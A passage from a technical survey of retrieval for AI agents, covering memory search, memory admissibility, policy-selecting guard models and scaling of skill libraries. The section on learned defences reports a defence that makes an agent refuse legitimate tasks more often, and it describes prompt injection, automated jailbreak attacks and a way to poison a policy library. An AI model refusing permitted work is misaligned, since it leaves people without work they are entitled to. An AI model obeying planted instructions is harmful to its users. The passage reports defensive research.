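$$\text{score} = (1-w)\,b + w\,c$$

Here $w$ is the weight on embeddings, $c$ is the cosine similarity, and $b$ is the BM25 score, rescaled so that the best candidate gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The weight can change which memory ranks first. Suppose one memory has $b = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, and another has $b = 0.4$ and $c = 0.9$. With $w = 0.3$ the first scores higher, 0.85 to 0.55, and with $w = 0.7$ the second scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65.

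No single weight for embeddings suits every question. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of 1,978 questions about ten long conversations, the best fixed weight for a small model's embeddings was zero. That setting ranked a correct result first for 53.9 per cent of questions. Choosing the best weight for each question with hindsight would have raised this to 65.7 per cent, but neither simple rules nor a trained classifier could predict which weight to use.

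Users' preferences are especially hard to find. On LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories, Engram ranked the right session first for 81.0 per cent of all questions but for only 36.7 per cent of the 30 about preferences. A stored preference is rarely worded like the question it helps answer. A good answer to a request for dinner ideas, for example, might depend on an old remark about giving up meat.

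Some systems look beyond the direct matches and follow links between records. HippoRAG v2 uses a language model to extract people, places and facts from each passage, and connects them in a graph. It then ranks the graph's contents with personalised PageRank, which works like a walker who starts from the items that match the query, follows links at random, and keeps jumping back to the start. The ranking $r$ satisfies

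$$r = (1-d)\,s + d\,P\,r$$

where $s$ spreads the starting probability over the matching items, $P$ holds the probabilities of moving along each link, and $d$ is the chance of following a link instead of jumping back. Items that the walker visits often rank highest. If a user asks for the address of the conference where Ana is speaking, the query matches a note that Ana is speaking at a conference in Lisbon. The link through the conference leads to another note with the venue's address, which doesn't mention Ana at all.

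### Longer histories

Retrieval latency barely increased when Omri and colleagues extended one user's history from about 64,000 tokens to about a million. But a fast search can still return the wrong memories, and even when it returns the right ones, the agent can misread them.

Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, measured how answers changed when the evidence stayed fixed and the history around it grew. They used LongMemEval questions that each depended on an average of 1.2 past sessions. The agent first had access to only those sessions, about 4,200 tokens in total. The researchers then added 100, 200, 300 and finally 400 other sessions, which brought the history to about a million tokens. The added sessions were complete conversations, some possibly on similar subjects, so they competed with the evidence for places in the search results.

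An attempt succeeded only if the final answer was correct and the agent had called its memory no more than twice. Shao and colleagues applied this limit only after the attempts had finished. The table shows results for a small and a large model from the Qwen3 family, released in 2025. The success rates for Mem0 are calculated from its two failure rates.

| Memory system | Agent model | Success, no added sessions | Success, 400 added | Too many calls, 400 added | Wrong answer within limit, 400 added |
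|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG | Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 58.2% | 0% | 41.8% |
| HippoRAG | Qwen3-235B | 84.8% | 68.8% | 0% | 31.2% |
| LiCoMemory | Qwen3-8B | 53.5% | 52.2% | 38.6% | 9.2% |
| LiCoMemory | Qwen3-235B | 81.4% | 80.1% | 2.0% | 17.9% |
| Mem0 | Qwen3-8B | 43.6% | 13.0% | 1.4% | 85.6% |
| Mem0 | Qwen3-235B | 23.2% | 16.8% | 79.2% | 4.0% |

HippoRAG searches once per question, so it never exceeds the limit on search calls, and its whole loss comes from wrong answers. LiCoMemory lets the agent search in several steps. The small model exceeded the limit about as often with no added sessions (37.2 per cent) as with 400, so the length of the history doesn't explain its poor result. Raising the limit to five calls increased the small model's success rate with 400 added sessions to only 63.1 per cent. The large model usually stayed within the limit, and its results hardly changed as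 the history grew.

With Mem0, the small model tended to stop early with a wrong answer, while the large one kept searching. The 79.2 per cent figure measures excess calls, so some of those attempts may have ended with the right answer. Mem0's results come from 500 questions and the others from 2,000, so small differences between systems are unreliable.

The experiment shows that irrelevant history alone lowered HippoRAG's score by 16 to 20 points, but it doesn't show which step caused the drop. The model that graded the answers was given only the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer. Shao and colleagues didn't check whether each search had returned the evidence, so a wrong answer could come from the search or from the agent misreading good results. The drops were also smaller when the researchers repeated the test on LoCoMo.

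### Accuracy, waiting time and cost

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is a much longer test that better shows how finding evidence differs from using it. Its 451 questions cover what an agent should have learned from earlier work on shopping, forum and office-software websites: page layouts, how actions change a page, the steps in common tasks, and recurring problems. Some questions rest on a false premise that the agent has to notice. The smaller of the two histories contains 100 recorded task attempts (25 million tokens), and the larger contains about 500 (115 million tokens).

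Each memory system returns up to 200,000 tokens of evidence, and the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, answers from it.

| Memory system | Accuracy, 25M tokens | Accuracy, 115M tokens | Time per query, 115M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search over recorded pages | 42.8% | 38.1% | 0.1 s |
| The same search, plus notes on each attempt | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0.3 s |
| AgentRunbook-R | 58.6% | 57.0% | 25.8 s |
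| Codex, a coding agent, searching files | 69.9% | 68.7% | 185.8 s |
| AgentRunbook-C | 74.9% | 70.1% | 139.9 s |

AgentRunbook-R keeps recorded pages, changes caused by actions, and notes on procedures in separate collections. A model writes search queries for the collections it needs. AgentRunbook-C saves every attempt as a file and gives a coding agent instructions, a summary of the files and a script for inspecting them. The coding agent reads promising files before deciding what to return, which is why this method is more accurate but takes more than two minutes.

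Part of the accuracy gap may come from the models, since the coding agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini while AgentRunbook-R used the smaller Qwen3.5-9B to write its searches. Unlike Shao and colleagues' test, comparing the two histories also doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the larger history has a different set of attempts for each question.

Wu and colleagues also skipped the search and gave Qwen3.5-9B the attempts that contained the answer. It correctly answered 59.6 per cent of the questions that had no false premise. When they gave it only the relevant parts of those attempts, plus notes, accuracy rose to 82.5 per cent. A memory system can therefore find the right record and still fail because it returns too much of it.

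Building a memory store can take more resources than searching it. Omri and colleagues gave nine memory systems five chat histories totalling 1.8 million tokens and asked 300 questions, using Qwen3-32B on one graphics processor. The totals below cover building the memories and answering the questions.

| Memory system | Accuracy | Total time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 on the original text | 47.0% | 16 minutes | 582 kJ |
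| HippoRAG v2 | 44.3% | 44 minutes | 1,339 kJ |
| A-Mem | 42.7% | 11.8 hours | 14,864 kJ |
| Mem0 | 32.0% | 4.0 hours | 4,878 kJ |
| Letta | 27.7% | 14.4 hours | 15,429 kJ |

The extra processing did not improve overall results here, but the test may favour BM25 because many of its tasks reward exact recall. On harder categories of question, the more structured systems narrowed the gap with BM25 or overtook it. Mem0 is slow to build, but its retrieval took about a tenth of a second because it searches a compact list of facts. This can suit a stable history that users query often.

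A slow build also delays new memories. In one experiment, Omri and colleagues replayed a series of dependent tasks with a new session every five seconds. BM25 indexed a session in about a millisecond, while Mem0 and MIRIX took around ten seconds, and some sessions took more than 100 seconds. If the system answers without waiting for indexing to finish, it searches a store that lacks the latest sessions. Five seconds is a short interval for a personal assistant, but programs that hand work to one another can easily start sessions that often.

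Letta, A-Mem and MIRIX consult the existing store whenever they add to it, so each addition uses more tokens as the store grows. Their total token use rose faster than the length of the history.

### Relevant memories that the agent should not use

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context*, distinguish a memory's relevance from its admissibility. A relevant memory could help to answer the question. An admissible one is also permitted for this person, purpose and time. They give examples from two public benchmarks:

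| Question | Memory found | Should the agent use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which ingredients did Monica choose at the market? | Another person's note about smoked trout and greens at the market | No, it belongs to someone else |
| Which Lisbon date belongs in my out-of-office reply? | Departure on 7 March | No, a later message replaced it |
| Which details about my phone can you still use? | The user's battery-charging habits | No, the user asked the agent to forget them |
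| How has the timing of my metformin changed? | Earlier times for taking the medicine | Yes, the question is about the past |

Deleting old facts isn't a complete solution, because whether a memory is admissible depends on the question as well as the memory. In the Lisbon example, the 7 March departure is wrong for an out-of-office reply but necessary for an account of how the trip changed.

Wang and colleagues check whether a memory belongs to the right person or project, whether policy permits its use, and whether its age suits the question. The memory is admissible if all three answers are a clear yes and inadmissible if any is a clear no. Otherwise the case is unresolved, so missing information doesn't count as permission.

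The simplest safeguard is to search only the memories filed under the right account or project, as identified by a trusted label. On 3,767 questions, this raised the share of needed memories in the top 20 from 43.2 to 53.3 per cent. It also cut the average number of comparisons per question from about 90,000 to 1,551. Searching a random pool of the same size found only 6.1 per cent of the needed memories, so the smaller pool alone doesn't explain the gain. Three models that answered from the results became 5.3 to 6.8 points more accurate.

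The test favours this safeguard because every memory needed for an answer was correctly labelled. When Wang and colleagues corrupted the labels, the safeguard's advantage became unreliable once a fifth were missing or swapped.

Restricting the search also does not check whether a memory is from the right time or allowed by policy. Among searches that found at least 80 per cent of the needed memories, the restriction reduced results about the wrong person from 8.4 per cent to zero. The share from the wrong time barely changed, from 1.9 to 1.7 per cent. The share that policy disallowed rose from 9.4 to 10.1 per cent, although two human annotators hardly agreed on which memories were disallowed.

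Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash to spot inadmissible memories from their text in 72 cases, and both did badly. When a filter could wrongly reject at most 1 per cent of the needed memories, GPT-5.6 Sol caught no violations, and no setting of Gemini 3.6 Flash met the limit. The text of a memory often doesn't show whose it is or whether a later message replaced it.

The model that writes the answer sometimes ignores an inadmissible memory. In 16 constructed scenarios, putting a relevant but inadmissible memory in the prompt did not make GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.6 Flash more likely to disclose its contents. DeepSeek V4 Pro disclosed them 15.6 percentage points more often, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.1 to 31.2 points. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a system should exclude such memories before the model reads them.

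### Choosing a safety policy

Policies raise a similar problem, because a rule that suits one setting can be wrong in another. For example, an employee may delete files freely in a personal workspace but need approval in a shared one. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to choose the rules that apply before it judges whether another agent has behaved safely.

The guard reads a complete record of the agent's work and a short description of what each policy covers. It requests the full text of up to five policies, then labels the behaviour safe or unsafe and explains why. The released library contains 30 policies with 358 clauses, so the guard can read every description. A much larger library would need an initial search to narrow the list, as large skill registries do.

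Jiang and colleagues built the guard from a model with 4 billion parameters and more than 20,000 synthetic records, each paired with a correct policy. They trained it first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. During reinforcement learning, the share of cases in which the guard retrieved the correct policy rose from about 94.4 to 98.5 per cent. The number of policies it requested per case also rose, from 1.9 to 3.2. Since a case counts as a success if any of the requested policies is the correct one, some of the improvement may come from requesting more.

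The training libraries also contained decoys, synthetic policies that the guard was supposed to reject. It selected them less than 1 per cent of the time. This shows that it learned to recognise the decoys in its training setting, but no attacker had designed them to get a particular policy chosen.

Enlarging the library from 10 to 50 policies lowered selection accuracy from about 99.4 to 97.1 per cent, but the guard detected unsafe behaviour slightly better. Jiang and colleagues measured detection by F1, a score out of 100 that combines how much unsafe behaviour the guard catches with how often its warnings are right. Averaged over six benchmarks, F1 rose from 86.1 with 10 policies to 88.1 with 40, and was 87.9 with 50. A larger library makes the right rule harder to find but may also cover more situations, and the test did not separate these two effects.

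The complete guard scored 88.2 overall, modestly better than the 85.8 scored by a version trained without the policy selection step. One of the six benchmarks contains only unsafe behaviour, so it can't measure false alarms. The tests also assume that the library contains an applicable policy, but a real organisation's rules may be missing, outdated or in conflict.

### Learning policies from attacks

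*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) derives its policies from successful attacks. After each task, a language model reads the full record and judges whether the agent did something harmful. If so, another model call turns the episode into a reusable policy, which states when it applies, what warning signs to look for and how to respond.

The system arranges these policies in a tree, with general rules above specific ones. It compares the name of a new policy with existing names to find related rules. A model then decides whether to merge the new policy with one of them, group it with similar rules, make it their parent, or start a new branch.

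Before the next task, the system embeds the user's request and ranks the policies by the cosine similarity between the request and each policy's full text. It selects three, with no more than two from the same family, and adds them to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before it starts, along with the general rule above each. If an attack is hidden in an email or web page, the agent hasn't read the malicious text when this search happens, so the system has to find a useful policy from the user's ordinary request alone.

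Le and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the content an agent reads. They counted an attack as successful if it achieved the attacker's goal. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the defence cut the attack success rate from 49.0 to 0.42 per cent, and the agent completed 89.7 per cent of ordinary tasks with or without it. The best competing defence cut the rate to 3.7 per cent.

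They also used automated attackers that revise harmful requests after seeing the agent's replies. An attack succeeded if the agent complied. The results below show the effect of adding one part of the memory at a time.

| Memory available to the agent | AutoDAN-Turbo attack success | X-Teaming attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Records of earlier successful attacks | 42.3% | 19.7% |
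| Policies written from those records | 28.1% | 14.0% |
| Policies arranged in a tree | 17.8% | 7.8% |

Keeping records of attacks accounts for most of the reduction, and turning those records into general rules adds a substantial further reduction. The results are weaker evidence about retrieval from a large store, because the library held only 14 policies, written from 11 harmful episodes, in one test and 40 in another. Choosing three policies and their parents from so few is much easier than choosing them from thousands.

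The selection rule sets no minimum similarity, so harmless requests receive security policies too. On the harmless tasks of AgentHarm, a benchmark of agent misuse, adding the 14-policy library lowered the agent's score from 66.9 to 64.7 per cent and raised unnecessary refusals from zero to 5.1 per cent. Letting the system keep adding policies during those tasks lowered the score to 63.1 per cent. The judge had mistaken some legitimate tasks, such as paying an investigator through a site on the Tor anonymity network, for harmful ones. The system turned those mistakes into policies, which then blocked similar tasks.

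The same route could let an attacker influence the library. Le and colleagues assume that the attacker can change the user's request or the content the agent reads, but can't write policies directly. However, any episode that the judge considers harmful can produce a new policy, so an attacker might arrange an episode that leads to a rule against ordinary work. The attack rates above measure whether the agent misbehaved, so they don't show how likely this is. Results for planted tools and memories don't show it either, because here a judge and a policy-writing model process the attacker's text before anything enters the store, and the resulting policy reaches the agent as an instruction.

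## How accuracy and cost change as a tool or skill library grows

The policy libraries in the last section held a few dozen rules at most. A tool or skill store can hold thousands of entries, and each new one is another candidate that may outrank the right one. A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not a measurement, gives a sense of the problem. Suppose each distractor has a probability $p$ of scoring higher than the right entry, independently of the others. With $N$ distractors, the right entry comes first with probability $(1-p)^N$. It reaches the top-k if fewer than $k$ distractors beat it:

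$$P(\text{in top-}k)=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{N}{i}p^i(1-p)^{N-i}$$

With $p = 0.001$, a distractor beats the right entry only once in a thousand comparisons, but the chances add up:

| Distractors | Right entry comes first | Right entry is in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.6% |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% | 2.9% |

Among 10,000 distractors, ten beat the right entry on average, so a list of five rarely includes it.

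Real distractors aren't independent, because they all compete with the same right entry for the same request. Hardly any distractor outranks that entry when the request matches it closely, but many do at once when the request is vague. Suppose no distractor outranks the right entry for nine requests in ten, and each does so with probability 0.01 for the tenth. The average probability is still 0.001, but the right entry now comes first for about 90 per cent of requests, whether there are 1,000 distractors or 10,000. The effect also depends on what the new entries do. Adding 20 transcription tools could easily push the right speech-to-text tool down the list, while adding 10,000 cooking tools would barely affect its rank.

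### Choosing from a list in the context

When the library is small, the operator can skip the search and put every name and description in the model's context. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) measured how well GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose from such lists. The skills were synthetic, with one-line descriptions, and each request had one correct skill. The models had to answer with a skill's identifier, so they could not decline to choose.

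Both models chose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time from lists of up to 20 skills, but only about 20 per cent of the time from 200. Li fitted this curve to the results:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx\frac{\alpha}{1+(N/\kappa)^{\gamma}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of skills, $\alpha$ is the accuracy on short lists (about 0.97), $\gamma$ controls how steeply accuracy falls, and $\kappa$ is the list size at which accuracy drops to half of $\alpha$. The value of $\kappa$ was 91.8 skills for GPT-4o-mini and 83.5 for GPT-4o. The fitted curve falls more gradually than the phase transition Li describes, in which accuracy holds steady up to a threshold and then collapses. For GPT-4o-mini, the curve gives an accuracy of about 90 per cent at 20 skills, 72 per cent at 50, 45 per cent at 100 and 20 per cent at 200.

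The way Li built the lists may explain much of the decline. The full pool had 40 categories with five skills each. A skill appears with an average of 0.4 others from its category in a random list of 20, and with all four in the full list of 200. A model that always found the right category and then guessed among its five skills would score 20 per cent on the full list, about what both models scored. This suggests that $\kappa$ depends on how many similar skills the pool contains, though it doesn't prove the models were guessing.

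Another of Li's experiments supports this reading. Li gave each skill zero, one or two competitors with similar descriptions but different functions, such as averaging numbers instead of adding them. Without competitors, both models were right every time, even with 20 skills. One competitor per skill lowered accuracy by 7 to 30 percentage points, and two lowered it by 17 to 63. With ten skills and two competitors for each, GPT-4o scored 70 per cent and GPT-4o-mini 37 per cent, so the larger model was much better at telling similar skills apart.

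A longer list also means a longer prompt, which could itself confuse a model. To test this, Li added instructions of about 30, 100 or 300 tokens to every skill. With 150 skills, accuracy hardly changed as the instructions grew from roughly 4,500 to 45,000 tokens in total. The added text came from templates, so it may have been easy to ignore, but the result suggests that similar skills hurt accuracy more than length alone.

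Both models date from 2024, so neither value of $\kappa$ is a safe estimate of a current agent's limit. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-USE*, tested eight newer models with 79 real skills and 177 tasks. Their agents saw each skill's name and description and could choose whether to open the full instructions. In one experiment, the researchers put the right skill in a list of 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills and filled the other places with randomly chosen distractors.

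The agents usually opened the right skill when it was the only one listed. They did so less often when the list grew to 10, especially with weaker models, but going from 10 to 30 made little difference. With the longer lists, almost all failures were runs in which the agent opened no skill. Agents chose a wrong skill in no more than a few per cent of runs, mainly when that skill had a broad description, as the software architecture skill did.

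These results don't contradict Li's, because the two tests allow different mistakes. Li's models had to choose a skill, so every mistake meant choosing the wrong one. The agents in Han and colleagues' test could ignore the list, and random distractors seldom resemble the right skill closely enough to be mistaken for it. Thirty skills is also too few to test the steepest part of Li's curve.

Whether an agent opens a skill also depends on its harness, the program that runs the model and manages its tools and context. Han and colleagues ran the main benchmark in two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. The table also shows the weighted share of a skill's required steps that the agent carried out after opening it.

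| Model | Opened the skill, Claude Code | Opened the skill, Codex | Steps followed, Claude Code | Steps followed, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.2% | 96.6% | 62.5% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.6% | 83.6% | 60.6% | 62.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.0% | 88.1% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 83.3% | 86.4% | 59.2% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 44.6% | 68.4% | 59.0% | 30.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 33.7% | 70.6% | 57.6% | 52.9% |
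| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.4% | 65.0% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.4% | 70.6% | 63.8% | 59.9% |

Changing the harness roughly doubled how often DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi opened the right skill. In Claude Code, these models opened it only about a third of the time, but when they did, they followed it nearly as well as the Claude models did. Putting the skill's full text in the context from the start also increased its use, mostly by models that rarely opened it themselves.

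Pushing agents to open skills more often also has drawbacks. Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that resembled a skill's subject but did not need the skill. The models that used skills best on the main tasks tended to be worse at avoiding unneeded skills on these tasks. Opening a skill and following it badly could also do harm. When an agent scored below about 0.5 out of 1 overall for using a skill, it completed less of the task than the same model did without skills.

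### Searching up to 100,000 skills

Larger stores need a search before the model chooses. In *SkillZip*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested search with the same queries as they enlarged the store from 200 to 100,000 skills. The queries came from SkillsBench, a benchmark of practical agent tasks. They compared their system, SkillZip, with SkillDAG, which links whole skills in a graph. SkillZip divides each skill into sections, such as its inputs, operations and checks, and searches those. A query about normalising spreadsheet headers can then match that one operation instead of a whole long skill.

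The table shows how often each system ranked a correct skill first and how often it retrieved a similar but wrong one. The search time is for SkillZip only.

| Skills in store | SkillDAG, correct first | SkillZip, correct first | SkillDAG, similar but wrong | SkillZip, similar but wrong | SkillZip search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 72.1% | 78.3% | 8.5% | 4.2% | 18 ms |
| 1,000 | 66.7% | 73.6% | 15.8% | 5.8% | 28 ms |
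| 2,000 | 61.9% | 72.4% | 21.4% | 7.2% | 36 ms |
| 10,000 | 52.4% | 68.9% | 34.5% | 9.8% | 72 ms |
| 100,000 | 41.8% | 65.1% | 48.2% | 12.4% | 248 ms |

Accuracy fell far more slowly than it would if distractors were independent. In that case, a system that ranks the right skill first 72.1 per cent of the time among 200 skills would do so only about 19 per cent of the time among 1,000. SkillDAG did so 66.7 per cent of the time among 1,000. In these results, making the library ten times larger lowered accuracy by 10 to 14 points for SkillDAG and 4 to 6 points for SkillZip.

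Most of SkillDAG's loss in accuracy came from retrieving the wrong skill when a similar one was correct. The rate of these errors rose by almost 40 points, while accuracy fell by 30. If both rates cover the same queries, other errors must have become less common. This agrees with Li's finding that similar entries do more harm than library size alone.

Tan and colleagues ran both systems themselves and may not have got the best performance from the rival system. The results also don't show that a large store needs SkillZip's approach. Zheng and colleagues' trained embedding model and reranker, which don't use a graph, ranked a correct skill first for 74.0 per cent of requests in a store of about 80,000, although their requests and store were different. Few studies measure one system as its store grows. Yubo Li (2026) notes in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers, that benchmarks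 often report final performance but not how it changes along the way.

### What the length of an embedding limits

A larger store also contains more possible combinations of entries, and when a request needs several tools, the search must return one particular combination. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that an embedding's dimension (the number of values it contains) limits how many combinations a search can return.

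They considered a store of $n$ entries in which every possible set of $k$ should be the top-k for some query. Each entry in the set must score at least $2\gamma$ higher than every entry outside it, so that small errors don't change the result. With embeddings of dimension $d$ and length 1, this is possible only if

$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d$$

The left side is the number of different sets of $k$ entries, and each set needs its own query. If two queries return different sets, some entry must score at least $2\gamma$ above another for the first query and at least $2\gamma$ below it for the second. This is possible only if the two queries' embeddings are at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around the query embeddings therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius $1+\gamma$. In $d$ dimensions, the large ball has $(1+1/\gamma)^d$ times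 the volume of a small one, so there can be at most $(1+1/\gamma)^d$ queries.

Weller and colleagues take $\gamma = 0.1$ as a typical value, which means a gap of 0.2 in cosine similarity. At that value, embeddings for a store of 100,000 entries need at least 10 dimensions to retrieve every possible pair, 42 for every set of ten, 329 for every set of 100 and 2,334 for every set of 1,000. Many embedding models have 1,024 dimensions or more, so this bound doesn't rule out retrieving any set of ten entries an agent might need from such a store.

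The bound is a minimum, and embeddings need more dimensions in practice. Weller and colleagues also adjusted embeddings directly, without a language model, until every pair of documents was the top two for some query. For 100 documents, this took more than 18 dimensions, although the bound is 4. They increased the number of documents until the method failed and fitted a curve to the failure points. Extrapolating from these small experiments, the curve suggests that 1,024 dimensions could cover every pair among about four million documents. A real embedding model will do worse because it has to work from text it has never seen.

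The LIMIT benchmark has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 queries that ask who likes a particular thing. Each query matches exactly two people from the same group of 46, and the queries cover nearly every pair in that group. Even the best embedding models found less than about 20 per cent of the matching documents in their top 100 results. When the store held only those 46 people's documents, no embedding model found every match even in its top 20.

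That last failure evidently occurs because the models can't produce embeddings that keep so many overlapping combinations apart, even when suitable embeddings exist. Directly adjusted embeddings solved the 46-document version with 12 dimensions, and the models tested had between 1,024 and 4,096, so dimension can't be the main reason. Unfamiliar subject matter doesn't explain the failure either, since training a model on similar queries raised recall in the top ten only from near zero to 2.8 per cent, while training it on the test queries let it learn most of the answers.

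LIMIT is deliberately extreme, since few users want every possible pair of tools. A calendar tool and an email tool are often useful together, but most pairs in a large store never are. An agent can also avoid the problem by searching for one tool at a time, because the same bound requires only five dimensions for single entries in a store of 100,000.

The results don't show that reranking or hybrid search will fail. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 documents and 1,000 queries at once, answered every query correctly. A reranker also reads the text itself, so the embedding's dimension doesn't limit how well it judges the entries it receives. BM25 came close to a perfect score on the full test because it has a separate dimension for every word in the vocabulary. But when the researchers replaced the documents' words with synonyms in the 46-document version, BM25's score fell by more than 89 per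 cent, compared with 39 per cent for one of the embedding models.

Hybrid search could combine these strengths, but Weller and colleagues left it for later work. The theorem suggests that it would help, because adding a BM25 score to an embedding score gives the same ranking as joining the two lists of numbers into one much longer embedding, which raises the limit on combinations considerably. Whether the results improve would still depend on how well the two scores work together.

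Longer embeddings can improve retrieval, but not for every task. In *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 4 million and about a billion parameters to produce embeddings of different lengths, from a quarter or less of the usual length to 16 times it. On searches like those in the training data, longer embeddings kept improving the results, but by smaller and smaller amounts. On less similar searches the effect was harder to predict, and for some tasks longer embeddings made the results worse. The training data consisted mainly of web-search questions, so the effect on tool searches may also be hard to predict. Storage grows in proportion to embedding length. At four bytes per number, 100,000 entries take about 0.4 gigabytes with 1,024 dimensions and 1.6 gigabytes with 4,096.

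### The cost in tokens and time

Without retrieval, an agent reads a list of every entry in the store, so the number of tokens grows with the store. With retrieval, it reads only the top-k entries, which take about the same number of tokens however large the store is. In a store of 1,000 skills, Tan and colleagues found that the full text of the top five took 6,958 tokens on average. At 30 tokens per name and description, listing all 1,000 skills would take 30,000 tokens, more than four times as many. Listing every skill and then opening one would use fewer tokens than reading the top five in full only if the store held no more than about 190 skills.

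The top-k text is a small part of what an agent reads, however, because its harness normally sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. Providers can reuse their earlier processing of the unchanged part, known as cached tokens, and usually charge less for it. Tan and colleagues added up the tokens for whole tasks, using the model MiniMax-M2.7 and 1,000 skills:

| Average per task | No retrieval | SkillDAG | SkillZip |
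|---|---|---|---|
| All input tokens | 2,429,237 | 2,782,696 | 1,473,532 |
| Input tokens not cached | 78,081 | 76,880 | 62,526 |
| Tokens written by the model | 34,592 | 31,963 | 20,601 |
| Tool calls | 32.9 | 36.9 | 28.9 |
| Time | 465 s | 430 s | 339 s |
| Task score | 17.2% | 27.3% | 33.3% |

SkillDAG scored much higher than the agent without retrieval but used 15 per cent more input tokens in total, most of them cached. Retrieval therefore doesn't always reduce token use, since an agent with useful instructions may work on a task for longer.

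SkillZip used about 1.3 million fewer input tokens per task than SkillDAG, but very little of that reduction came directly from shorter skill text. SkillZip gave the agent 1,941 tokens of instructions at a time, compared with 3,103 for SkillDAG. Sending the extra 1,162 tokens at each of 37 steps would add only about 43,000. Most of the reduction must come from agents taking fewer steps and accumulating less text, which is also how Tan and colleagues explain it.

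Shorter instructions help only if they keep what the agent needs. In tests by Tan and colleagues, the agent's task score was 33.3 per cent when SkillZip compressed the skills to 1,941 tokens, but 25.5 per cent when a general text-compression method shortened them to the same length. Supplying all the relevant sections without SkillZip's compression took 6,716 tokens and gave 31.0 per cent. Raising SkillZip's limit from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens improved the score by 9 points, while raising it from 3,000 to 5,000 added less than one.

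The search itself takes little time by comparison. SkillZip's search took 13 times as long with 100,000 skills as with 200, but a quarter of a second is still minor in a task that lasts more than five minutes. These times leave out the language-model call that analyses the task before the search. Building the graph for 100,000 skills took 178 seconds, not counting the language model's work of reading every skill and extracting its sections, which is probably the larger part of the work for a store that size.

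### Whether graphs and hierarchies help

A graph can help by changing which entry ranks first or by bringing in related entries that the task needs but the request doesn't mention. Graph-of-Skills, an earlier system, follows dependencies between whole skills to retrieve a connected group. Tan and colleagues compared it with the other methods on SkillsBench and on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks with only 37 skills. The ranking column is for SkillsBench with MiniMax-M2.7.

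| Method | Correct skill first | SkillsBench score, MiniMax-M2.7 | SkillsBench score, GPT-5.2-Codex | ALFWorld success, MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | – | 17.2% | 27.4% | 47.1% |
| Embedding search | 3.6% | 10.4% | 21.5% | 50.7% |
| Graph-of-Skills | 50.6% | 18.7% | 34.4% | 54.3% |
| SkillDAG | 66.7% | 27.3% | 36.8% | 67.1% |
| SkillZip | 73.6% | 33.3% | 43.0% | 79.3% |

All three graph systems did much better than embedding search, but the embedding search was very weak. With 1,000 skills to search, it ranked a correct skill first for 3.6 per cent of queries, while Zheng and colleagues' untrained embedding models did so for more than half in a far larger store. Tan and colleagues suggest that text common to many skills made the skills' embeddings hard to tell apart. Beating such a weak search doesn't show that a graph would improve a good one. On SkillsBench, the embedding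 search lowered both models' scores by 6 to 7 points compared with no search.

The evidence for SkillZip's lead over SkillDAG is firmer. Over five repeated runs with MiniMax-M2.7, the lead averaged 6.0 points on SkillsBench, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.8 to 8.1. But it seems to come mostly from searching sections of skills. When Tan and colleagues made SkillZip use whole skills, it ranked a correct skill first for 66.7 per cent of queries, the same as SkillDAG, and its task score fell to 27.9 per cent.

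The graph's links mattered more for completing tasks than for ranking. When SkillZip no longer added everything a chosen section depends on, it still ranked a correct skill first for 72.1 per cent of queries, but its task score dropped from 33.3 to 28.6 per cent. An agent that finds the operation for exporting a spreadsheet may still fail if it never receives the step that prepares the data.

In Zhang's tests of complete tool sets, the dependency graph did slightly better than embeddings on AppWorld but worse on MCP-Bench. A graph can add the right companion tools only if its links are correct and the search starts from a suitable entry.

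Keeping those links correct takes continuing work. SkillZip uses a language model to identify what each section needs and how to check its result. When Tan and colleagues corrupted 10 per cent of this information, the task score fell from 33.3 to 31.6 per cent. When they corrupted 40 per cent, it fell to 24.1 per cent, below SkillDAG's score.

They also tested a growing library. They started with 500 skills, added the other 500 in ten batches, and changed some of the required checks halfway through. The final score was 28.7 per cent when they left the original graph alone, 30.1 per cent when they added new sections without reorganising it, and 33.6 per cent when they rebuilt the whole graph after each batch. Updating only the affected parts scored 33.2 per cent with about a fifth of the computation needed for rebuilding, not counting the language model's initial processing of the skills.

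In a hierarchy, the model picks a category and then an entry within it, rather than following links between entries, so it never has to compare the whole store at once. Li tested this with up to 120 skills in groups of three. For the larger lists, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from about 45 per cent with a single list to between 83 and 85 per cent with two steps, and GPT-4o's rose from about 63 to 72 per cent.

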